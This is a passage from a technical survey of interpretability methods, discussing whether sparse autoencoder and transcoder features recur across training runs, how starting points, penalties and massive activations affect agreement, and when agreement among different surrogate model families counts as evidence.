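They also gave a theorem about two dictionaries of the form D = W·A, built from data matrices A and A′ that differ by at most ε:

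‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k·ε + 2√k·min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

Here k is the number of features, and the norm ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. For two runs on identical data, ε is 0 and the bound is 2√k·‖A‖. Any two dictionaries of this form satisfy that bound, whatever their weights, because neither can have a norm above √k·‖A‖. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect repeated runs to agree.

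### A shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the agreement to how training starts. The pseudocode that Fel and colleagues published initializes Λ to zero and W to the identity matrix, so each direction starts exactly at one cluster centre. All runs use the same centres, so their decoders are identical before training. Only the encoder weights and the order of the data differ between runs. The TopK SAEs in the comparison started from a different random decoder in each run.

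Brzozowski and Chung used two sets of activations to separate the effect of the restriction from that of the starting point. One was the example that Fel and colleagues had published, DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, and the other came from layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160M. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average similarity after one-to-one matching, so a lower distance means closer agreement.

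| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, starting at cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, starting at cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE that started at the cluster centres agreed across runs far better than one with a random start, and better than the archetypal SAE. With the same start, adding the archetypal restriction made the runs agree less and explain less variance. When Brzozowski and Chung switched off the restriction in an archetypal SAE, the results exactly matched those of the ordinary SAE started at the cluster centres, because the two models are then the same.

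Another experiment on Pythia gave each archetypal run its own random W and Λ but kept the centres the same. The distance, this time measured to the nearest match, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Two ordinary TopK runs with random starts reached 0.17. When archetypal runs started identically, their distance stayed at about zero, so those runs could not test convergence. Brzozowski and Chung call agreement at the end of training stability. They call convergence from different starting points stabilization, and only stabilization suggests that the data determine the solution.

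An SAE can learn many dictionaries of similar fidelity, but the shared starting point repeatedly leads runs to nearly the same one. Training recipes like this would probably make runs agree on almost any network.

The experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of one language model, with no search over settings. The archetypal runs with random weights may also have converged slowly because a random mixture of cluster centres is a poor place to start. A defender of the archetypal method could argue that starting from the centres is not arbitrary, since they come from the data. The fairest test of that argument would have each run compute its own clusters from a different sample of the data, which Brzozowski and Chung did not do. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

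Brzozowski and Chung also criticise the similarity measure. If the average activation is far from zero, all the cluster centres look alike because they share a large component in that direction. Before centring, pairs of cluster centres had an average similarity of 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2. After Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation, both figures were about zero. If the shared component contributes 0.36, two directions of equal length reach a similarity of 0.7 when their remaining parts have a similarity of only 0.53, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.53 = 0.70.

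Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove this component. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code, though the published figures may have come from other code. Either way, the starting point is the stronger explanation, because a component that adds 0.30 cannot explain most of a score of 0.93, and the table's distances come from centred activations.

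The criticism does not apply to some of the original results. Fel and colleagues made images by combining four objects and checked whether single features could detect each object. On DINOv2, Archetypal SAEs reached an accuracy of about 0.95 and TopK SAEs about 0.81. These scores do not depend on comparing runs, so the difference may reflect a real advantage of the restriction, the starting point or both.

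### Weight penalties and dictionary size

Other ordinary choices change how much runs agree. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. When the encoder and decoder started independently, 3.6 percent of features had a match above 0.7. When the decoder started as a copy of the encoder and its directions were held at length 1, the share was 48 percent, but it was only 1.7 percent for the same SAEs under a stricter measure that also required the encoder directions to match.

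Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights when training on Pythia-70M. By the strict measure, the share of recurring features rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent of the features still in use. But in the SAEs with 40 active features per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 features in use. The number of recurring features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small one without the penalty to check.

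### Important features that fail to recur

Disagreement between runs can be misleading too. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by how much the language model's prediction error rose when they set the feature to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models, the 50 most important features recurred at rates of 5 to 11 percent, compared with 47 to 63 percent for the whole dictionary. Taken at face value, this would mean that the features the model relies on most are accidents of training.

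The cause is a known peculiarity of language models, which produce a few extremely large activation values called massive activations. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance lay along a single direction. Call it v, with length 1. An SAE can reconstruct v with one feature that points along it. It can also use two features,

0.6·v + 0.8·u and 0.6·v − 0.8·u

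each with an activation of 0.83, where u is any direction perpendicular to v. The u parts cancel and the v parts add up to v. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so if it has room for both features, the two solutions have the same loss. Another run may choose a different u, perpendicular to the first. Its features then have a similarity of only 0.36 to those of the first run, although both runs reconstruct v perfectly.

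The example also shows why such features look important. Removing one of them leaves 0.5·v − 0.67·u, which contains a large u component that the network never produced. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature perpendicular to v, and this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole feature. The importance score therefore mostly measured how much the SAE's features depended on one another.

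When Delisle and Tan removed v from the activations before training and added it back to the output afterwards, the 50 most important features recurred at rates of 73 to 99.5 percent in the affected models. The rate for the whole dictionary stayed at 44 to 68 percent, so massive activations explain only the disagreement among the most important features.

They also tried a penalty on the size of the activations. In the example, the two-feature solution has a total activation of 1.67 and the single feature has 1, so the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2, the recurrence of the top 50 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. But 73 percent of the top 50 still pointed partly along v, and the number of such features in the dictionary rose from 65 to 1,307 per run. The penalty had made the runs spread v over many features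 in a similar way instead of giving v its own feature, so their agreement is no evidence that the network divides v like that.

High fidelity can hide the same problem. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only two thirds of the variance outside v.

### Different features in the same subspace

Repeated runs can also find different directions within the same space. Suppose a network uses ten dimensions with no preferred axes, and each run describes them with its own ten perpendicular directions. A direction from one run would have an average similarity of about 0.5 to its nearest match in the other, so most features would fail to recur even though both runs found exactly the same space.

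Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that the training recipe produces some of the agreement between runs in 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Most features were either stable, recurring in nearly every run, or unstable, recurring in almost none. The unstable features occupied about 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, measured by effective dimension, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions worked almost as well on another, so the unstable features occupy a similar region in each run.

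This region is large, however. In a 768-dimensional space, a fixed 475-dimensional subspace contains on average 62 percent of a random direction's squared length. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would therefore overlap a good deal, so only overlap beyond that level shows that the runs found the same structure. The classifier is better evidence because it can succeed on another run only if the unstable directions differ from the stable ones in the same way in both runs.

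The unstable features also mattered less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of stable features and random sets of unstable ones, making the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable sets still harmed reconstruction and prediction much less. Delisle and Tan did find important features that were irreproducible, but these were only about 1 percent of each dictionary. Across whole dictionaries, they too found that important features tended to recur slightly more often.

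### Matched directions and matched effects

Two features with closely matching directions may still affect the output differently, because they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from an image's activations at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's match from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

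In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs and tested 2,560 matched pairs. The share that passed was 12 percent at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 percent at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70 percent at layer 11 of DINOv2. The SAEs in the last setting had half as many features, and with the full number only 41 percent passed, so dictionary size strongly affects agreement here too.

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, so the pairs that did pass were not matched by chance. But the usual threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder similarity was too lenient, since 208 of the 512 pairs above it at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

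A formula for what the two features contribute at the edited layer explains why. Let c be the similarity of their decoder directions, ρ the similarity of their activations across inputs, and r the ratio of their activation sizes. The squared difference between their contributions, divided by the squared size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2·r·c·ρ

The smallest possible value is 1 − (c·ρ)², reached when r = c·ρ. It is 0.25 or less only if c·ρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a direction similarity of 0.7 therefore cannot make nearly the same contribution, even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. In Li's first set of test images, this comparison predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

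Such a test shows that two runs found features with the same effect, but it doesn't show that training gave the network a matching concept, because the SAEs' shared training recipe could have produced the agreement. Li did not repeat the test on a null network.

### Varying one part of the recipe at a time

Published comparisons vary different things between runs, so their figures are hard to compare. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights but kept the data order fixed, while Fel and colleagues changed the data order but kept the decoder's starting point fixed. In Li's experiments, the same seed set both the starting weights and the data order, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

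An analyst can find out what causes the agreement by training three pairs of SAEs. One pair shares its starting weights but not its data order, another shares its data order but not its starting weights, and the last shares neither. If only the first pair agrees closely, the agreement comes from the shared starting weights. Measuring the distance between the runs in each pair throughout training shows whether they converged or stayed close from the start.

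The analyst can then keep the trained SAEs and change only the measure of agreement, for example by centring the activations, also requiring encoder directions to match, or comparing the effects of removing each feature. If the agreement disappears, it came from the measure. If individual features disagree between runs, removing a dominant direction such as v or comparing subspaces can reveal structure that the runs share.

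Runs that start from different points could still agree because of the penalty, since it could lead all of them to learn a memorising feature like the one in Olah's toy transcoder. Varying the strength of the penalty is a better way to check whether it causes the agreement.

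## What agreement between different families adds

Surrogates from different families have less in common than SAEs trained from different seeds, which share the same form and usually the same penalty. If a linear model, a decision tree and a polynomial all show that raising x₁ raises the network's output, no single family's form can explain the agreement. How much the agreement adds depends on whether each family could have shown a different effect, and on what the families still share.

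### Which families count

Semenova and colleagues allow one tolerance set to mix several kinds of model, with a single threshold measured from the best model of any kind. For the earlier network x₁ + x₂·x₃, suppose the margin is 0.02 in R². A quadratic reproduces the network exactly, so the set contains only surrogates with an R² of at least 0.98. Additive surrogates, including linear ones, reach at most 0.75 and are excluded. Every remaining surrogate combines x₂ and x₃, and this consensus is true because the network combines them too.

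The result changes if the analyst measures each family's threshold from that family's own best member. Linear surrogates with an R² between 0.73 and 0.75 are then included again, and in all of them x₂ and x₃ act separately. No statement about the interaction holds in every set, so the analyst reports nothing about it.

A common fidelity threshold excludes a limited family only if the limitation lowers that family's fidelity below the threshold. If the network computes x₁ + x₂, a linear surrogate is exact, and a tree that cuts each input's range into eight equal intervals has an R² of 0.984. Both pass. The tree's output jumps at every split and the linear surrogate's never jumps, so the two disagree and the consensus rule returns no finding about jumps, although the network has none.

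Requiring every family to agree rules out any true conclusion that one of them cannot express, and adding families makes this worse. An analyst can never conclude that inputs interact if the families include linear models, or that the output is smooth if they include axis-aligned trees.

A better rule is to count a family as evidence about a property only if some of its members have the property and others don't. The same family can then be evidence about one property but not another.

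| Family | Do inputs interact? | Does the output jump? | Does x₂ have an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Never | Never | Able to disagree |
| Quadratic polynomials | Able to disagree | Never | Able to disagree |
| Axis-aligned trees | Able to disagree | Always, unless constant | Able to disagree |
| Trees with linear models in the leaves | Able to disagree | Able to disagree | Able to disagree |

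Linear and quadratic surrogates agree that the output never jumps, but they would agree on this for any network. Linear surrogates and trees disagree about jumps whenever the tree has a split, which is just as uninformative. Only trees with models in their leaves can provide evidence about whether the network's output jumps.

A surrogate family can show whether a network has a property only if some of its members have the property and others lack it, but this is not sufficient. The linear family contains both steep and flat lines, yet its best approximation to x·sin(x) is flat. An analyst therefore has to test the whole procedure, including the fitting, on networks that have the property and on networks that lack it.

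In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuit discovery, which searches a network for a small set of connections that is enough to perform a task. On a copying task, they found different circuits for common and rare tokens, but the circuits worked about as well on each other's tokens, so they found no reliable evidence of different mechanisms. To check that their tests could detect a difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying a token from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different ones, and the same tests detected a difference.

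### The gain from each extra family

Suppose that several families are able to disagree about a property, and that the network lacks it. Each family may still show the property by mistake, with probability a. If the mistakes are independent, k families all make the same mistake with probability aᵏ, which shrinks quickly. But something the families share may also make all of them show the property at once. If that happens with probability s, the probability of false agreement is

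s + (1 − s)·aᵏ

Suppose a is 0.3, s is 0.1, and every family shows the property when the network has it. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by the probability of false agreement.

| Families | Probability of false agreement | Likelihood ratio | Ratio with no shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.181 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.124 | 8.0 | 37 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 9.3 | 123 |
| 5 | 0.102 | 9.8 | 412 |

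The ratio never exceeds 1/s, which is 10 here, however many families agree. Someone who starts at even odds can reach a probability of at most 91 percent, and someone who starts at 10 percent can reach at most 53 percent. After the third family, looking for a way to lower s is more useful than adding a fourth.

If the families have different error rates, the product of those rates replaces aᵏ. A family that shows the property whatever the network does has an error rate of 1, so its agreement leaves the product unchanged and adds no evidence.

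Families can also miss a property that the network has. Suppose each family shows a real property with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Four families then all show it with probability 0.41 if it is real, and the likelihood ratio is 3.8, lower than the 4.1 for agreement among three families. If exactly three of the four show it, the ratio is 6.0. One exception can strengthen the evidence because a cause that affected all four families would have left no exception. This holds only if the shared cause does affect every family and the exception comes from a family that is able to disagree. It is still a reason to record which families show a property, not only whether all of them do.

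### What different families still share

Surrogates of different forms are usually fitted to the same inputs. The earlier network x₁ + max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 2) equals x₁ when no input exceeds 1, so linear models, trees and quadratics fitted in that range will all assign no effect to x₂ and x₃.

Different families usually minimise the same loss too. The earlier network computes x₁ and adds 2 whenever x₂ and x₃ both exceed 0.9. A surrogate that leaves out the addition fails to explain about 3 percent of the variance, whatever its form. With an R² threshold of 0.95, every family that can approximate x₁ closely will therefore have members in the tolerance set that omit the addition.

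A third shared cause is a bias toward simple functions. When two inputs are nearly copies of each other, a sparse linear model and a small tree can both mistakenly leave one out, the linear model because of its penalty and the tree because it has few splits.

Climate science has a similar difficulty. Pirtle et al. (2010) pointed out that modellers often drew confidence from agreement among climate models, although nobody had evaluated how independent the models were.

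Philosophers have disputed the value of such agreement for decades. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006) answers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober's objection that agreement among models is a form of confirmation that uses no new empirical evidence and works only in unusual circumstances. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen quote a passage in which Levins describes models that have different simplifications but "a common biological assumption". Agreement among such models cannot test the assumption they share. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* takes a middle position, that agreement can raise confidence step by step but high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. The ceiling of 1/s implies the same requirement.

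An analyst can measure the probability of false agreement with planted networks, which are built so that their true mechanism is known in advance. The analyst builds many that lack the property, fits all the families to each, and counts how often every family shows the property anyway. Comparing this rate with the families' separate error rates shows whether their errors have a shared cause. In the example, each family is wrong on 37 percent of networks, so three independent families would all be wrong on about 5 percent. A joint error rate of 12 percent would show a shared cause. If the families never falsely agree on 30 planted networks, the probability of false agreement is below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies to a trained network only to the extent that the planted networks resemble it.

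### The Rashomon Quartet

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built an example of four kinds of model that fit equally well and give different accounts of the same data. They generated the data from

y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) + noise

with a third input, x₃, that has no effect. All three inputs have variance 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. They fitted a linear model, a tree of depth three at most, a random forest and a small neural network. On test data, all four had an R² of 0.729 and a typical error of 0.354.

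These models are fitted to data, but the formula can stand in for the network that a surrogate would imitate. Because of noise, even the formula reaches an R² of only about 0.76, so each model's fidelity to the formula is roughly 0.95.

Biecek and colleagues used partial dependence to compare models of different forms. It sets one input to a chosen value in every row of the data, averages the model's output, and repeats this for other values. The resulting curve has the same meaning for a tree as for a linear model. Tan and colleagues note that partial dependence recovers the separate curves of an additive function even when inputs are correlated. But with a correlation of 0.9, it also averages over combinations that hardly ever occur, such as x₁ = 2 with x₃ = −2, where the data don't constrain the models. These combinations may account for some of the differences between the four models.

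| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Strong effect | One third of the weight of x₁ | No effect |
| Linear model | Strongest | Less than a third of x₁ | Small, negative, not significant |
| Decision tree | The only input used | Unused | Unused |
| Random forest | Twice as strong as the others | Positive effect | Positive effect |
| Neural network | As important as x₂ | As important as x₁ | Rises in places and falls in others |

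The four models agree only that x₁ has a strong positive effect, which is true. The consensus rule protects the analyst from believing in x₃, but it also loses x₂. The tree family can use x₂, so it counts as evidence here, but it leaves x₂ out because x₁ replaces it almost perfectly. The best possible function of x₁ alone has a fidelity of 0.986 to the formula. Biecek and colleagues add that a tree chooses its splits one at a time and can use up its few splits on the dominant input.

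Counting the models that use each input does not separate x₂ from x₃ well, because three of the four use x₂, and three use x₃ if the linear model's small coefficient counts. The direction of the effect separates them better. The output rises with x₂ in all three models that use it, but with x₃ it falls slightly in the linear model, rises in the forest, and does both in the neural network. Agreement on a direction is stronger evidence than agreement that an input matters, because different families are less likely to agree on a direction by mistake.

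An analyst who has the network rather than only a dataset can also settle the question by changing the inputs one at a time. In the formula, changing x₃ while holding x₁ and x₂ fixed leaves the output the same, and raising x₂ from 0 to 1 with x₁ at 0 raises the output by 0.20.

The example shows that such disagreement is possible but not how common it is. Biecek and colleagues tuned the formula by hand and tried about a thousand random seeds for the training data until the four fits matched to the third decimal place.

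Their appendix has a simpler pair that can be worked out exactly, and it shows two families agreeing on something false. The function is

f(x) = sign(x)·|x|^0.366

with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the exponent is (√3 − 1)/2. One family contains the lines b·x, and the other contains steps that equal −c for negative x and c for positive x. The best line has a slope of 1.27 and the best step has a height of 0.73. Both have an R² of 0.928. At x = 0.5, the line gives 0.63 and the step gives 0.73, while the function equals 0.78. Both are too low everywhere between x = 0.43 and x = 0.69, so the two families agree on an upper limit that the function exceeds. They also agree that f(−x) = −f(x). That is true here, but every member of both families has this symmetry, so the agreement is built in.

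### When agreement tracks the truth

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, simulated many datasets with known formulas, trained several models of nearly equal accuracy on each, and explained the models with SHAP and LIME. When the explanations of different models agreed more, they also matched the formula better, especially in how they ranked the inputs by importance. Agreement between the models' predictions was a poorer guide to whether the explanations matched the formula.

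This supports the consensus rule, within limits. SHAP and LIME are both additive, so all the explanations have the same form. Correlation between inputs was the main reason explanations failed to match the formula, but it lowered agreement only slightly, so agreement may do little to reveal the most common error. Wang and colleagues treat low agreement as a clear warning but don't take high agreement as a guarantee that the explanations are correct. Averaging the explanations of several models improved them modestly but left some large errors.

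### Transcoders and the network's own neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with sparsified MLPs, another kind of sparse surrogate, which keep the network's own neurons but use only the most strongly active ones on each token, typically about 50. Neurons in these models can activate positively or negatively, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count the two signs as separate features.

Many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They examined 13 open transcoders for models of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6 to 37 percent of the dictionary, with a larger share in larger models, and accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all feature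 activations.

This agreement is informative because transcoder features don't have to match neurons. They can point in any direction, and most match no neuron. The features that do match seem to be the ones that reflect the layer's computation. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, but it fell to about 0.05 without these features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. By their counts, about 90 percent or more of the neuron features in one run had a match in the other, at every dictionary size from 32,000 to a million. Among the non-neuron features, the share with a match fell from about 9 percent to 1 percent as the dictionary grew.

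The starting point can also produce this agreement. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder at the neurons' directions, with a little noise, 92 percent of features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron after training, compared with 11 percent from a random start. As with the SAEs that started at cluster centres, matches from a random start are much better evidence than matches from a start at the neurons' directions. In one kind of transcoder, the neuron features turned about 90 degrees from their starting directions, while the other features stayed fairly close to theirs.

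Interventions support the neuron-level explanation in at least one case. Earlier research traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three transcoders, and removing those features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94 to 31 percent. No other features had a strong effect.

The two families also differ in fidelity, and which one does better depends on the measure. The sparsified neurons, with a learned linear correction to their output, preserved the language model's predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders explained more of the variance in the layer's output. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures. A tolerance set defined by variance explained could therefore exclude the surrogates that best preserve the model's predictions.

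Transcoders also have features for pairs of words that no single neuron represents. For 1,500 common word pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best feature and looked at the text that activated it most. The transcoder's feature was active on the right pair 76 percent of the time, while the neurons almost never were. An analyst who required both families to agree would discard all these features. That might be too strict. It might also be correct, because word pairs are regularities of the text, and SAEs find single-word features even in random networks. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model really represents the features that transcoders find beyond the neurons. Fitting transcoders to a random network would show how many word-pair features come from the text alone.

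A transcoder and an MLP are also similar in form. Both add up the contributions of many units, each of which writes one fixed direction. This similarity could explain part of the transcoder's success, and the transcoder might do worse on a network that computes differently.

### A planted network that is also a language model

*Sparse Transformer* makes it possible to test this suspicion. It describes a planted five-layer network that learned to predict real text. It was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step sets all but the eight most active to zero. Each MLP's output on any token is therefore exactly a weighted sum of eight known vectors.

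The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the third of the five layers, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each neuron's true output vector, they found the most similar vector in the surrogate's decoder. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. In 256 dimensions, 8,192 random vectors would average about 0.24, so both did better than chance, but neither recovered the neurons exactly.

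The SAE still reconstructed 96 percent of the variance, although its decoder had room for all the true vectors.

The transcoder had an advantage because it had the same form as the network, including the same number of active units. The researchers therefore changed how it selects active features.

| Setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active (as in the network) | 0.709 | 0.464 |
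| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder kept its lead in every setting, so an exact match in the selection rule does not explain it. *Sparse Transformer* attributes the lead to the task, because a transcoder has to imitate a computation while an SAE only has to rebuild an output. The control is narrow, though, because in every setting the transcoder still had one layer, the correct number of features, and features that each read one direction and write one. A surrogate whose parts apply whole linear transformations would be a stricter test.

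Because the score averages over the true vectors and not the learned ones, it also fails to directly penalize a surrogate for features that match no neuron. Averaging over the learned vectors as well would expose these features.

The researchers trained 35 such models, one for each combination of seven widths and five sparsity settings, all with the same random seed and order of training data. One of the sparsity settings puts no limit on active neurons. An analyst could fit the same sparse surrogates to the limited and unlimited models. If both sets of surrogates showed equally few active parts, that low count would come from the surrogates' penalty.

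Another of the paper's experiments could help with the dispute about neurons. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, leaving about 8 percent of the variance unexplained. Each neuron of the dense MLP responded to a mixture of roughly 150 neurons of the sparse layer, often with unrelated meanings. A transcoder fitted to the dense MLP could reproduce its 1,024 mixed neurons or recover some of the sparse layer's 8,192 specialised ones. An analyst could measure which it does, because both sets of vectors are known.

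The known vectors are a more reliable reference than the meanings assigned to them. Automatic descriptions of the sparse network's neurons scored 0.87, against 0.61 for a dense network that predicts text equally well. The sparse network is small and was trained only on children's stories, so surrogates that succeed on it may fail on a larger model.
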